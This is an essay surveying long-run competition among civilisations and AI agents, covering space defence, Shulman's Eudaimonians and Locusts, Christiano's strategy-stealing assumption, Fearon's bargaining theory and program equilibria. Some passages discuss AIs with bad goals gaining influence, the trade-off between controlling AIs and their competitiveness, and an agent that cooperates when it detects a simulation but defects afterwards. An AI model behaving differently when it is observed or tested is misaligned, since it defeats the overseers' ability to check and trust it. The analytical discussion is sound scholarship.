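The argument is also stronger against conquest than against destruction. Hanson allows that long-range weapons might destroy an oasis with little effort even if nobody could capture it. An attacker who wants resources gains little from that, but one who wants to eliminate a future competitor, or who hates what the other side is doing, may think it worthwhile. This would still be existential competition, which requires only that the loser disappear.

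### The expansion of the universe

Toby Ord, a philosopher who was also at the Future of Humanity Institute, describes the limits on how far civilisations can reach in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, even a signal sent today at the speed of light can reach only galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light years. That region contains roughly 20 billion galaxies, and its volume shrinks by about one part in five billion each year.

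Two civilisations now more than 33 billion light years apart can never compete for anything, since no galaxy is within reach of both. If they are between 16.5 and 33 billion light years apart, they could compete for the galaxies between them but could never attack each other's home. Sandberg notes that settlers could permanently escape their own civilisation by settling somewhere beyond its reach.

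The expansion of the universe will eventually separate all galaxies except those that gravity holds together in groups and clusters. Sandberg estimates that these groups and clusters will lose all contact with one another in around 100 billion years. Competition between them will then end, whatever their inhabitants value and even without an agreement. Competition within each group could continue. Ours includes the Milky Way, Andromeda and several dozen smaller galaxies, enough for a very large number of rival powers.

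Until then, the expansion of space both hinders and helps attackers. It delays them and weakens the impact of missiles sent over very long distances, but it also helps slow an invasion fleet, so the fleet needs to carry less fuel for braking.

### Would a settled cosmos be violent?

In *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks* (2018), Émile Torres argued that settling space would make catastrophic war much more likely. Settlers would adapt to different environments and redesign themselves until they became separate species, with minds and politics the others could hardly understand. No government could keep order among them, because its messages and police would take years or millennia to arrive. They would therefore live in what Thomas Hobbes called a state of nature, with weapons able to destroy whole worlds. Since none could be sure of the others' intentions, each would have a reason to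 strike first. Torres concluded that humanity should put off colonising space for as long as possible.

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, reached a similar conclusion in *Dark Skies* (2020), which focuses more on the solar system. Anyone who can steer an asteroid away from the Earth can also steer one towards it. Colonies on Mars or among the asteroids would gain this power as they became independent, and their inhabitants would gradually come to see people on Earth as aliens. Deudney recommends giving up large-scale colonisation for the foreseeable future.

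Ćirković replied to Torres in 2019 in the same journal, *Futures*. He agreed that any strategy for the far future should account for the risk of vast suffering, but he found the Hobbesian picture flawed and unconvincing. He was more worried that people would take such arguments too seriously and delay or prevent human flourishing in space. The Earth is also not a permanent refuge, since the Sun will eventually make it uninhabitable.

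Torres's argument is weakest on distance. Torres says that distance would prevent anyone from governing the settlements, but the delays that keep police away would also hinder an army. Hobbes thought the state of nature was dangerous because even the weakest person can kill the strongest, for instance while they sleep. If settled worlds could reliably defend themselves, that reason would not apply to them, and a lack of government might do them little harm.

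Distance may also remove the reasons for fighting. *Space settlement and the time of perils* points out that Bolivia and Bhutan do not go to war, presumably because they have little to do with each other. It also mentions a theory that barriers such as the Amazon have helped keep South America relatively peaceful. But the essay warns that harmful information, such as a misaligned AI or a dangerous ideology, could spread between settlements at the speed of light. Physical defences would not protect against a message that persuaded its readers to lower them.

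These objections apply less to Deudney's argument, because light crosses the solar system in hours and the planets follow predictable orbits. Both sides may be right about the distances they mainly have in mind, since the solar system could be very dangerous for independent powers even if civilisations in different galaxies never fight. Expansion would begin at close range, so a civilisation would face the more dangerous period first.

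### How confident can anyone be?

A commenter on Carlsmith's 2025 talk estimated a chance of about 80% that defence has the advantage in most respects. Carlsmith had argued for constraining locust-like agents. The commenter replied that leaving them completely unrestrained would lose only about 20% of the future's value in expectation, because other agents could keep what they held if defence had the advantage.

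The 80% is a personal judgement, and to get from it to a 20% loss, the commenter must also assume that patient settlers keep pace with locust-like ones in the race for new galaxies. Strong defences protect territory that someone already occupies. If locust-like settlers reached new galaxies sooner, they would take a larger share of the universe without attacking anyone, and strong defences would then protect their gains too.

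Carlsmith says he is no expert on the physics, but he is surprised by how confidently people tell him that space warfare favours defenders. If they are wrong, he expects arms races that agreements could not stop, because an agent that valued weapons for their own sake would gladly keep building them.

The same commenter listed a danger that would make ordinary defences useless. Empty space may be in a "false vacuum", a state that is stable for now but could collapse into one with lower energy. The collapse would spread at almost the speed of light, without warning, and destroy everything it reached. *Destroying the universe* gives a probability of about 90% that we live in a false vacuum and about 25% that someone could trigger its decay on purpose. It describes doing so with the resources of one solar system as very unlikely.

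If triggering the decay were possible, a single small power could threaten everyone within its reach, and no amount of territory or industry would protect the others. The essay concludes that it would be unwise to let anyone settle space without restrictions. This danger differs from being outcompeted, since whoever caused the decay would normally gain nothing. But every settlement would need to be policed, which long distances make almost impossible.

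### Meetings between civilisations

A civilisation might solve all these problems among its own members and then meet another that had not. Finnveden observed that competition would begin again at that point. Two civilisations with separate origins would have had no chance to settle anything in advance.

How often expanding civilisations compete for space depends on how far apart they arise. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson et al., 2021) estimates this distance for "grabby" civilisations, which keep expanding, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising there. The model has three parameters: how steeply the chance of a civilisation appearing rises with time, how often civilisations appear overall, and how fast they expand.

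The first parameter is fitted to the number of difficult steps in the evolution of life on Earth. The estimate of the second assumes that the date of our own appearance is typical of civilisations that might become grabby. The argument for a high expansion speed is that we see no alien regions in the sky. If such civilisations expanded slowly, their light would reach us long before they did, and we would probably have noticed some. If they expand at close to the speed of light, they arrive soon after they first become visible.

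On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and if we expanded too, we would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. By Ord's count of galaxies, a territory that size would be a sphere with a radius of about 280 million to 1.9 billion light years.

Carlsmith is not convinced by the grabby model. He thinks the simplest explanation for why we see no aliens is that life is extremely rare and the universe very large, and he would not be surprised if nobody else existed anywhere we could reach. He calls the model's reasoning very fancy by comparison. Much of it depends on treating humanity's date of origin as a random draw from the dates of all civilisations, and people who reject that step have little reason to accept the model's numbers.

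If the estimates are roughly right, both sides will have had hundreds of millions of years to perfect their technology before they meet. Neither would then have the kind of lead that European empires had over the societies they conquered. They would meet far from either home, along a border where each side had already settled the nearby galaxies. Defence looks strongest under these conditions, so the most likely outcome may be a stable frontier, with or without a treaty.

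Faster civilisations would still gain more territory. If neither were obstructed, a civilisation that expanded at 80% of another's speed would occupy only about half as much space in the same time. If Hanson's frontier model applied inside a civilisation, selection would also have most strongly shaped the members who met the neighbours first. A civilisation with a peaceful and varied interior might have settlers at its border who cared about little except moving forward.

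A civilisation would lose far less space by starting late than by expanding at a permanently lower speed. Suppose two civilisations begin 2 billion light years apart and both expand at almost the speed of light. If one of them spends 10 million years deciding what it wants before it sets out, the border will be 5 million light years closer to its home, which is half a percent of the distance it would otherwise have reached. But even a short delay could let rivals from its own planet take nearly everything. A civilisation that could restrain its own members would therefore have plenty of time to think, unless its neighbours were already close.

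Carlsmith accepts that restraint on Earth would be little help against a fully developed alien civilisation that sought only power. A civilisation that met one would either lose or have to join a wasteful arms race. He would attribute this to a failure to prevent such competition where the aliens came from, which nobody on Earth could have changed.

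## Can agents with other aims match the most competitive ones?

A patient agent that values art, friendship or happiness could compete as hard as one that wants only to expand. Those things use up resources that could have gone into growth, but the agent could put off pursuing them until its position was secure. The earliest argument of this kind that Assadi knows of is in Shulman's 2012 essay on settling space.

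### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start settling an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. If the two divided the universe without waste, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it all. Shulman therefore asks how much the Eudaimonians' aims would slow their expansion.

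He thinks that planning to create happy lives later would hardly slow a probe at all. A probe that can cross space and build copies of itself needs fuel, engines, factories and an AI with a vast store of technical and astronomical data. Instructions to create happy lives later might add one part in a billion to that data. Since the data would be only a small part of the probe's mass, the instructions might slow the journey by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light years behind the Locusts, which is less than four days' travel at the speed of light. Meteorite impacts and differences in the distances between stars would matter far more. Instead of a description of a good life, the probe could even carry just an instruction to obey later orders that followed behind the frontier.

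Only a finite number of galaxies are within reach, so the race ends long before this tiny lag can grow into a decisive one. In an endless universe, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light years behind after 10²⁴ light years, and the Locusts would have surrounded them and taken almost everything.

The result depends heavily on the size of the slowdown. Suppose the two civilisations start 10 light years apart, expand in every direction to a distance of 10 billion light years, and keep every galaxy they reach first. Without any accidents, they would divide the territory as follows:

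| Eudaimonians' slowdown | Lag after 10 billion light years | Eudaimonians' share |
|---|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | 0.01 light years | 49.96% |
| One part in 10 billion | 1 light year | 46% |
| One part in a billion | 10 light years | 12.5% |
| One part in 100 million | 100 light years | 0.01% |

The share collapses because the Eudaimonians win a galaxy only if they start closer to it by more than their lag, and they are never more than 10 light years closer to any galaxy. Accidents would make the outcome less extreme, because if arrival times varied randomly by thousands of years, a lag of 100 years would hardly affect who arrived first. The lag therefore has to be small compared with this random variation, and the lag from carrying a little extra data in a probe should easily be small enough.

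The Eudaimonians would burn some resources for speed too, because reaching more galaxies would leave them with more to use in the end. They would stop once burning used up more resources than it gained. As the reachable universe filled up, fewer galaxies would be left to win, so nobody who wanted to use the last ones would burn them.

Hanson commented that the strategy could work for settlers who held much of the early frontier, if they competed as aggressively as everyone else and used an oasis only once it was too far behind the frontier to affect the competition. But he warned that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. One reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

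Another reader suggested that a probe's goals might change on the way, and that mutants that had lost interest in happiness might spread faster than the rest. Shulman's essay relies on error-correcting codes to prevent such changes. The same reader thought that settlers might have to put all their resources into attack and defence to survive. Shulman answered that interstellar distances are very large. Threats might spoil plans to use a star's energy slowly over trillions of years, but settlers could use it up quickly instead.

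The danger of attack is the more serious objection, because people who save patiently gain nothing if they lose their savings. Assadi says the strategy depends on a period of secure defence and might also require people to give up consumption now for benefits in the far future. He is unsure whether either condition will hold.

### Does selection favour patience?

Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, extended the argument beyond space in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). He argues that anyone who cares about the distant future has reason to survive, gather resources and resist rivals, whatever they want the future to contain. For example, someone who hopes to fill the universe with happy people will not start by making people happy while a rival fills it with copies of themselves. He therefore thinks many people are mistaken to expect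 evolution to leave only selfish agents.

Creatures and organisations that pursue growth for its own sake have often beaten those that do not, which seems to suggest that agents with other aims cannot match them. Christiano blames this pattern partly on short-sightedness. Animals rarely plan today's actions around a distant goal, so they spread only if their immediate drives happen to make them. People also cannot pass on exact copies of their values. Children differ from their parents, and a charitable foundation has to hire staff from the general population, whose values slowly replace the founder's. Agents who could plan far ahead and choose their successors' values would have neither problem.

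Selection among such agents would favour patience. Suppose two investors start with equal fortunes and earn 5% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends enough each year to hold growth to 4%. After 1,000 years the patient investor's fortune is about 14,000 times the other's. Christiano expects that concern for what happens to oneself will lose influence in the same way, and thinks the future will probably be much more altruistic than the present.

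In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik accepts that some strategic altruists may survive but expects them to remain a minority. Companies and rich people already have a strong hold on governments, and he cannot see how caring about events a million years from now would help anyone displace them. They would also invest in advanced AI and try to influence its values. Egoists who expected to live for billions of years would be as patient as any altruist. He also thinks competition would weed out the emotions behind much of today's compassion, because that compassion is not part of any long-term plan.

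These doubts count against Christiano's optimism about altruism more than against the claim that patient agents can keep up. If patient egoists and patient altruists compete equally well, selection will neither eliminate the altruists nor make them a majority, and each group's share will depend on what it held at the start.

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk noticed that "values" in this debate can mean either goals that an agent pursues by whatever means work or the instincts and traditions by which an animal or a culture survives. Christiano's argument fits goals much better, because a planner can put off creating happy people, while a community that values a weekly day of rest cannot put it off for a million years without giving up its way of life.

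### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano later stated the idea more exactly in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with bad goals might use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would win the group about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence that it can later use for whatever it wants. Under this assumption, if people with good values started with 60% of the world's resources, they would end up with roughly 60% of the influence.

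The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any move and then follow that same strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof depends on both players being able to make the same moves, which may not be true of real competitors. Christiano meant the claim as an assumption to use in an argument, not as a proven result.

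People may care less about the long term than a single-minded AI would. Christiano acknowledged in the post that this could give such AIs a one-time advantage, but thought it would not change the basic argument. The computer engineer Wei Dai objected in the comments that even a one-time advantage could deprive humanity of much of the universe's potential value.

Dai also saw a conflict between control and competitiveness. An AI that follows its user's present wishes will go along with the user's mistakes, and the user may not understand a rival's complex strategy well enough to copy it. An AI that pursued the user's deeper goals directly would do better, but the user would have less control over it. Christiano replied that by present wishes he meant something like a wish to gain influence and stay in charge of it, as the user would judge after reflection, rather than specific orders such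 as starting a car company. Dai suspected him of using a narrow meaning when arguing that the AI would be safe and a broad one when arguing that it would be competitive.

That dispute concerns people who depend on AIs far more capable than themselves. An emulation or AI pursuing its own goals would not need approval from someone who could not understand its plans. For such agents, the harder problem is keeping the same goals long enough to act on them.

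### Will values and competition come apart?

If patient agents can always match their rivals, competition will eventually stop affecting which values survive. Some writers call this the "decoupling" of values and competition. Sceptics object that matching a rival takes extra work, because an agent that plans to enjoy its winnings later must make sure that its future self and its successors still want the same things. An agent that is content for any successor to hold power can skip this work and redesign itself more boldly.

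The same problem arises whenever an agent learns, changes or sends out copies. Some people give to charity while young because they fear losing the wish to give, even though they might have more to give later. Countries that founded colonies often lost control of them, yet some of those colonies became extremely influential. Complete carelessness is still a disadvantage, because a lineage has hardly spread if its descendants no longer resemble it. The sceptics expect the most successful agents to take some care over their successors' values, but less than they could. They also suspect that recklessness helps most near new frontiers, where there are unclaimed resources to grab, since the average lineage in a full region can only replace itself.

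Defenders of decoupling reply that passing on its goals would take a negligible share of an agent's resources. A civilisation that took stars apart for energy could check each successor ten times over using a tiny fraction of that energy, and it could lose everything if a successor turned against it. An AI would have to learn how to pass on its goals only once, after which each upgrade would be easy.

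The sceptics are less sure that giving minds the right goals would be easy, because those minds would keep growing more powerful. A superintelligence could probably do this for a human-level mind in minutes, but it might struggle to do it for another superintelligence built on a new design. Values might also keep changing for what would feel to the agents like a very long time before anyone could fix them in place.

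Much depends on whether an agent with other aims loses resources once or falls behind in every generation. Suppose one of two equal rivals spends 10% of its resources on a permanent solution. Its share falls from 50% to about 47% and stays there. If it instead shrinks by 0.1% relative to its rival in every generation, its share is still almost 50% after ten generations, but it is 27% after 1,000 and less than 0.01% after 10,000. A civilisation that settles the universe in a few long flights may go through only a handful of generations, while software that replaces itself every day goes through 10,000 in about 27 years.

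*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) makes a bolder claim for the sceptics' side. It grants that an intelligent agent could in principle have almost any goal, but argues that selection favours goals that lead naturally to greater intelligence, more options and a better understanding of the world. On this view, if values eventually converge on anything, it is the pursuit of intelligence itself, rather than human morality or paperclips. The argument assumes that agents pursue something more effectively when they want it for its own sake than when they want it only as a means. This is often true of people; someone who loves running usually trains more than someone who runs for their health. But an agent with complete self-control might be just as effective in either case.

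### Wasteful contests and unequal values

Even if keeping its goals fixed did not make an agent less competitive, the goals themselves might. Carlsmith distinguishes this problem from the competitive disadvantage of aligning AIs, which arises if it is harder to make them pursue good goals than easily measured ones such as clicks. He also distinguishes it from waste, as in an arms race where both sides may build huge arsenals when both would rather have small ones and spend the savings on something else. A utilitarian and an AI that wants to make paperclips could also race across the universe, burning galaxies that each would rather have used.

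Everyone in such a contest would gain by ending it, so Carlsmith is hopeful that better technology will help them coordinate. The utilitarian and the paperclip maker can also copy each other's every move until the end, when one creates happiness and the other makes paperclips, so neither has an inherent advantage.

Locusts are different because their goal is to burn resources. They have no reason to agree to slow down or to match a rival's restraint. Carlsmith compares cooperating with them to cooperating with a player who always defects. Copying them also fails if it means destroying the resources the copier hoped to use.

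### How good values might be a handicap

In Carlsmith's main example, a locust burns each galaxy it reaches to travel to the next one 1% faster. A patient rival would refuse to do this once it expected to lose more than it gained. But a locust that burns ten of its own galaxies to take one from a rival has a net loss of nine, while the rival has lost only one. The rival's disadvantage becomes large only if burning more keeps adding speed and each galaxy gained helps to win others. Judging by Sandberg's figures, the extra speed soon becomes very small for probes travelling close to the speed of light. Putting more resources into weapons might bring greater returns.

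Moral constraints could also be a handicap, since some agents refuse to lie, cheat or steal even when doing so would help them compete. This puts them at a large disadvantage only if dishonesty keeps working after others have learned to expect it. Among agents who can inspect one another's minds, being reliably unable to lie might even attract partners. A rule against striking first could be a much greater handicap if a single surprise attack could decide the contest.

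The most effective strategy might also involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which some agents would object to and others would not. An agent that cares about the victims may still go ahead if the harm is small compared with the good it can do later. When a reader worried that Shulman's probes might suffer, for instance, Shulman replied that they would consist mostly of fuel, shielding and machinery, with less room for computation. Caring about the victims is a serious handicap if the harm grows with the scale of the contest and gentler methods work much less well. Liberal societies have often outcompeted dictatorships, but Carlsmith points out that this evidence covers only about a century and very few of the possible political systems.

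Caring about fragile beings creates a different weakness. Biological humans need air, food and protection, but a civilisation that controlled whole star systems could supply a fixed number of them with a tiny fraction of its resources. The danger is greater if an enemy can threaten them with little effort and demand concessions. This would be easiest while they all lived on one planet.

Carlsmith also lists indifference to value drift, which is the same as the sceptics' argument about decoupling. The benefit of not guarding against drift matters much only if it recurs over a great many generations.

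Some values may spread more easily by persuasion than others. This would decide the long-run future only if many powerful agents remained open to changing their basic aims and bad values were more persuasive than good ones. Agents that fixed their goals early would be safe from manipulation but unable to learn that they were wrong.

Finally, agents who do not stop to think may act first, even if they would regret the result on reflection. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave the example of a race to launch space probes, in which anyone who wanted more time to decide what the future should contain would fall behind. Shulman's essay suggests a partial remedy: a civilisation could launch its probes at once with instructions to obey later orders, and do its thinking while they travelled. This would not help if the probes were badly designed. Haste is a large advantage only if an early lead is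 permanent and reckless agents usually survive their mistakes.

### Is there a most competitive set of values?

Carlsmith admits that his test of the assumption is "a little cheat-sy", because he can pick the rival from all possible value systems, and good values would likely be at a disadvantage against at least one of them. The rivals that actually arise may not include locusts, and they may have moral constraints and fragile dependants of their own.

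But competition can change values even if no full locusts appear. Agents sometimes start to want something for its own sake that they first wanted as a means, as misers do with money. If wanting power for its own sake gives even a slight advantage, selection could gradually push a population towards locust-like values.

There may also be no single most competitive type. Carlsmith thinks competition can run in loops, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The outcome would then depend on which rivals met, and no type would have to take over for good. For example, a simple self-copying machine might spread widely because nothing near it could stop it, then lose to a more intelligent rival that was better at solving new problems.

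Locusts could have a weakness of this kind. A locust that used up all its resources immediately would have no reserves for a long war, but saving some for later would mean giving up some of the speed that was supposed to make it win.

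## Could rival powers agree to stop competing?

The utilitarian and the paperclip maker would both do better by agreeing to divide the universe than by racing for it. War raises the same puzzle, since rulers keep choosing it even though it destroys things both sides want.

### Why rational rivals fight

The political scientist James Fearon gave the best-known answer in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). He asked why two rational states that understood the losses from war would ever fight, leaving aside leaders who misjudge those losses or make other people bear them.

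Suppose that powers A and B dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and they lose c_A and c_B respectively from the war itself. A can expect p − c_A from fighting, and B can expect 1 − p − c_B. Both therefore prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B, since B keeps the rest. If A wins with probability 0.6 and each side loses 0.1 from the war, A expects 0.5 from fighting and B expects 0.3, so both would prefer a settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7.

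The costs of war create this range, however uneven the two sides are. Fearon assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the two can divide the prize. He thinks indivisible prizes are rarely the real obstacle. States can pay for territory, as the United States did for Alaska, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

Fearon finds two better explanations for war. One is that each side has private information and a reason to lie about it. Suppose A knows about its own secret weapons and puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while B knows about its own and puts its chance at 0.6. A now wants at least 0.7 of the territory and B wants at least 0.5, which add up to more than the whole territory. They could correct their estimates by telling each other what they know, but each would get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, so neither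 can believe the other. Some advantages also disappear once the enemy knows about them. Before Japan defeated Russia in the war that began in 1904, many Russians thought little of the Japanese army. A historian whom Fearon cites suggests that this may have been because the army deliberately hid its abilities.

The other explanation is that states cannot guarantee they will keep to an agreement later. Suppose A and B agree on 60% for A. Assadi points out that A may make new demands once the added territory has strengthened it. If A's chance of winning a later war rises to 0.9, it can insist on at least 0.8, leaving B with no more than 0.2. B expects 0.3 from fighting at the start, so it fights then, unless it would hold its 40% for a long time before A demanded more. Both would have preferred a lasting 60–40 split, but A could not credibly promise one.

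Fearon explains preventive war in the same way. A rising power would gladly promise to behave well later if it is not attacked now. The declining power attacks because nothing will make its rival keep the promise.

### Peace without an end to competition

An agreement not to fight would leave much of the competition in place, because bargaining rewards some of the same traits as war. If A raises its chance of victory from 0.6 to 0.7, the range of shares both sides would accept moves up by 0.1 and A can demand more without fighting, so both sides have reason to keep arming. The side that minds losses least can also demand more. If A were a superorganism that regarded its dead as replaceable, it might count its losses from war as almost zero. With the original 0.6 chance of victory, its minimum share would then rise from 0.5 to almost 0.6.

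Agreements to limit growth are harder to reach than agreements to limit fighting. A power that expects to end up with 95% of all resources by peacefully outgrowing its neighbours will want about that share in any agreement, less whatever it saves by ending the race early. Rivals can therefore agree to reduce the waste of competing more easily than they can agree to change who wins.

### Revealing strength without giving it away

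Assadi discusses several technologies that might help rivals share information, including zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The United States might use one to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, without exposing the forces it would use. But such a proof would cover only data, so someone would still have to check that the data described real missiles.

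*Conditional Recall* (2025) describes a hypothetical drug that would let generals inspect each other's bases, negotiate based on what they saw, and then forget the secrets. Software minds might be able to do the same without a drug. If two powers both trusted a sealed computer, they could run copies of their negotiators on it, let out only the terms they agreed on, and delete the copies.

A leader's determination is harder to prove than the number of missiles a country has, and current lie detectors are apparently not very reliable. Assadi suggests that more reliable ones, or artificial decision-makers whose minds others could inspect, might solve this.

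### Making promises binding

Jon Hovi and his colleagues have proposed that countries signing an environmental treaty should deposit large sums, which they would lose if they broke it. Assadi thinks peace treaties could use the same method. In the example above, A could gain up to 0.4 by breaking the settlement, so its deposit would have to be worth more than that, or over two-thirds of what the settlement gave it. The deposit would also have to be out of A's reach. If A could recover it by winning completely, no sum would be large enough. Cryptographic services, whose main customers so far are criminals, can already hold deposits without a trusted bank.

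Bostrom and Shulman have suggested that rivals could jointly design "treaty bots", robots that would enforce an agreement autonomously. Each party would have to be sure that the other had not sabotaged the design.

A programming competition gives some reason for doubt. For the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, the organisers and the Nuclear Threat Initiative invented a disarmament treaty under which inspectors would use software to check whether an object was a nuclear warhead. The software would output only yes or no, to protect design secrets. Contestants had to write a version that looked legitimate to expert readers but accepted fakes, so that a country could get credit for destroying warheads it had kept. The winning program would accept an object containing very little fissile material.

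Rivals could read all of a shared machine's code and still miss a trap. We can't infer from the contest how often this would happen, because the organisers asked for tricks and picked the best one. The researcher Lennart Heim told Assadi that the winning trick might have failed in a programming language that allows mathematical proofs of what a program does. Even then, one party might misunderstand what the other had proved.

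Two agents could commit most thoroughly by rewriting themselves to pursue a single goal, which would leave neither with a reason to cheat. They would have to choose carefully how to combine their goals. Suppose each wants as many resources as possible for its own purpose. If the merged agent maximised 0.6 × (A's resources) + 0.4 × (B's resources), it would give everything to A's purpose. If it maximised (A's resources)^0.6 × (B's resources)^0.4, it would divide them 60–40. Each agent would also have a reason to misstate its goal before the merger, and either might keep a hidden copy of its old self.

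### Agents that read each other's code

Game theorists have a formal model of agents that are transparent to one another. It usually starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational players end up with 1 each.

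Now suppose each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before it chooses. The players are in a "program equilibrium" if neither could do better by submitting a different program. The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this example to work from the 1980s. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1, so cooperation is stable even though the players meet only once and nobody enforces it.

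Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that programs can sustain any achievable outcome in this way, as long as it gives each player at least as much as that player could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that the programs he used are so fragile that two versions of the same program, worded slightly differently, would defect against each other.

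Later programs analyse an opponent's behaviour instead of the wording of its code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot find such a proof and cooperate if the maximum length is large enough. This is surprising because each copy seems to need a proof about the other's proof, and so on without end.

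Proofs may be impossible to find if the opponent is a large neural network. Another type of program avoids this problem by simulating its opponent. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates without running the simulation. Otherwise, it cooperates only if the simulated opponent does. The simulated opponent may start a simulation of its own, but the chain ends after 20 programs on average. A player who always defected against this program would average a payoff of 1.2, well below the 3 from mutual cooperation.

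With three or more players, this method may never finish, because each simulation can start several others. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which limit how deep the simulations go. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot achieve every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

Real rivals would probably see only part of each other's workings. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this too, and found that with more transparency, programs could sustain more cooperation, and more cooperation emerged when more successful programs spread through a population. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, extended the model to agents with secrets that they can reveal conditionally. The extended model addresses Fearon's first cause of war as well as his second.

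All these models assume that the code an agent reads is the code its rival will run. A power could hand over fake code, or show its real code but keep an army which that code doesn't control.

### Binding threats

Binding commitments can also make bargaining more dangerous. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that credible commitments make agreements more stable but also make threats more effective. In Fearon's example, A might bind itself to fight unless it gets at least 0.68 of the territory, while B binds itself to fight rather than give A more than 0.52. Either commitment alone would lead to a peaceful settlement, but together they guarantee war.

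Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk study a partial remedy called a safe Pareto improvement. The parties agree beforehand to replace the worst results of failed bargaining with less destructive ones that leave none of them worse off. For example, they might simulate the war and accept the result, which would give A 0.6 and B 0.4 on average instead of 0.5 and 0.3. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a version that leaves no agent worse off than if it had conceded everything the others demanded, but this result depends on assumptions that the researchers do not yet fully understand. Agents may also demand more if failure would harm them less.

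### Would very intelligent agents act as one?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, expects advanced agents to overcome such difficulties. He wrote in 2022 that "any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent", even if someone tries to set them against each other. The usual argument is that these agents could modify themselves to make firm commitments, then share their code to prove they had done so. Assadi accepts that anyone confident of this could reasonably think an evolutionary future very unlikely.

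Assadi himself is not convinced. If future AIs resemble today's, their "code" will consist mostly of numbers learned in training, and they may understand it no better than people understand their own brains. He accepts that they might redesign themselves to be easier to read, because this would help them make deals. But technology may improve deception as much as detection, and he thinks it is too early to be confident about which will have the advantage.

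Simulating an agent gets around the opacity of learned minds only if the agent behaves the same way in the simulation as in reality. An agent that could tell the difference would cooperate in the simulation and defect afterwards. Greater intelligence might help a rival detect this deception, but it would also help the agent hide it. Yudkowsky's claim is more plausible for agents whose builders made them readable from the start than for powers that have spent centuries hiding things from one another.

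### Agreement without a ruler

People sometimes cooperate without any of these technologies. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin assumed that only a state could prevent people from ruining a shared resource, either by managing it or by dividing it into private property. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many counterexamples. One was the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey, which risked overfishing in the 1970s. The fishers limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots, far enough apart that boats didn't interfere with each other. They drew lots for the first day, then each moved over one spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. They enforced the rules themselves, which was presumably easy because a fisher would notice at once if somebody else had taken that day's spot.

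States did something similar when they phased out most uses of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although no world government could force them to.

In both cases, cheating could not bring lasting power. A fisher who took a better spot gained a day's catch, and a country that kept making CFCs could not use them to conquer its neighbours. Cooperation without a ruler usually depends on the threat that others will stop cooperating later. That threat does not deter a cheater who expects to eliminate them, and in existential competition a single successful breach may be enough to do so.

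Distance makes an agreement harder to enforce. A power 10 light years away would learn of a breach 10 years late, and its response would take at least another 10 years to arrive. In those 20 years, the cheater's economy would become about a million times larger if it doubled every year, but only 22% larger if it grew by 1% a year. Agreements should therefore be much easier to keep after growth has slowed, if several powers survive until then.

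### Alliances that cannot be broken

Even if bargaining fails and a general war begins, Bostrom thinks less competitive agents might survive it. He doubts that the war would simply pit eudaemonic agents against their more efficient rivals. Coalitions containing both would form and compete for the support of agents that had not yet joined. In human politics, a winning coalition can later abandon its weaker members. But more advanced agents might be able to commit permanently to an alliance, perhaps by scanning one another's minds and controlling their own motives. If so, eudaemonic agents that joined the winning side in time would be safe for good.

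Eudaemonic agents could have a strong bargaining position for a while. If two coalitions each had 45% of all military strength, eudaemonic agents with the remaining 10% could decide the war and demand a lot in return for their support, however inefficient they were in peacetime. But both coalitions might prefer to recruit agents that fight more efficiently, and eudaemonic agents that picked the losing side would probably not survive. Bostrom assumes that nobody uses a weapon that kills everyone, which he admits is a large assumption. He calls war a "costly and risky detour" to an alliance that agents could form without fighting, and he regards that alliance as a kind of singleton.

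### Those who refuse and those left outside

Fearon's argument requires that both sides dislike the costs of fighting. If war were worth an extra 0.1 to A instead of costing it 0.1, A would want at least 0.7 of the territory. B would never give more than 0.7, so they would have nothing to bargain over. A locust is in A's position in any race to burn resources. Assadi reports an argument that growing wealth could make conflict less attractive, because people who already have plenty may care little about having more. He adds that this is a fact about present human psychology, which could change.

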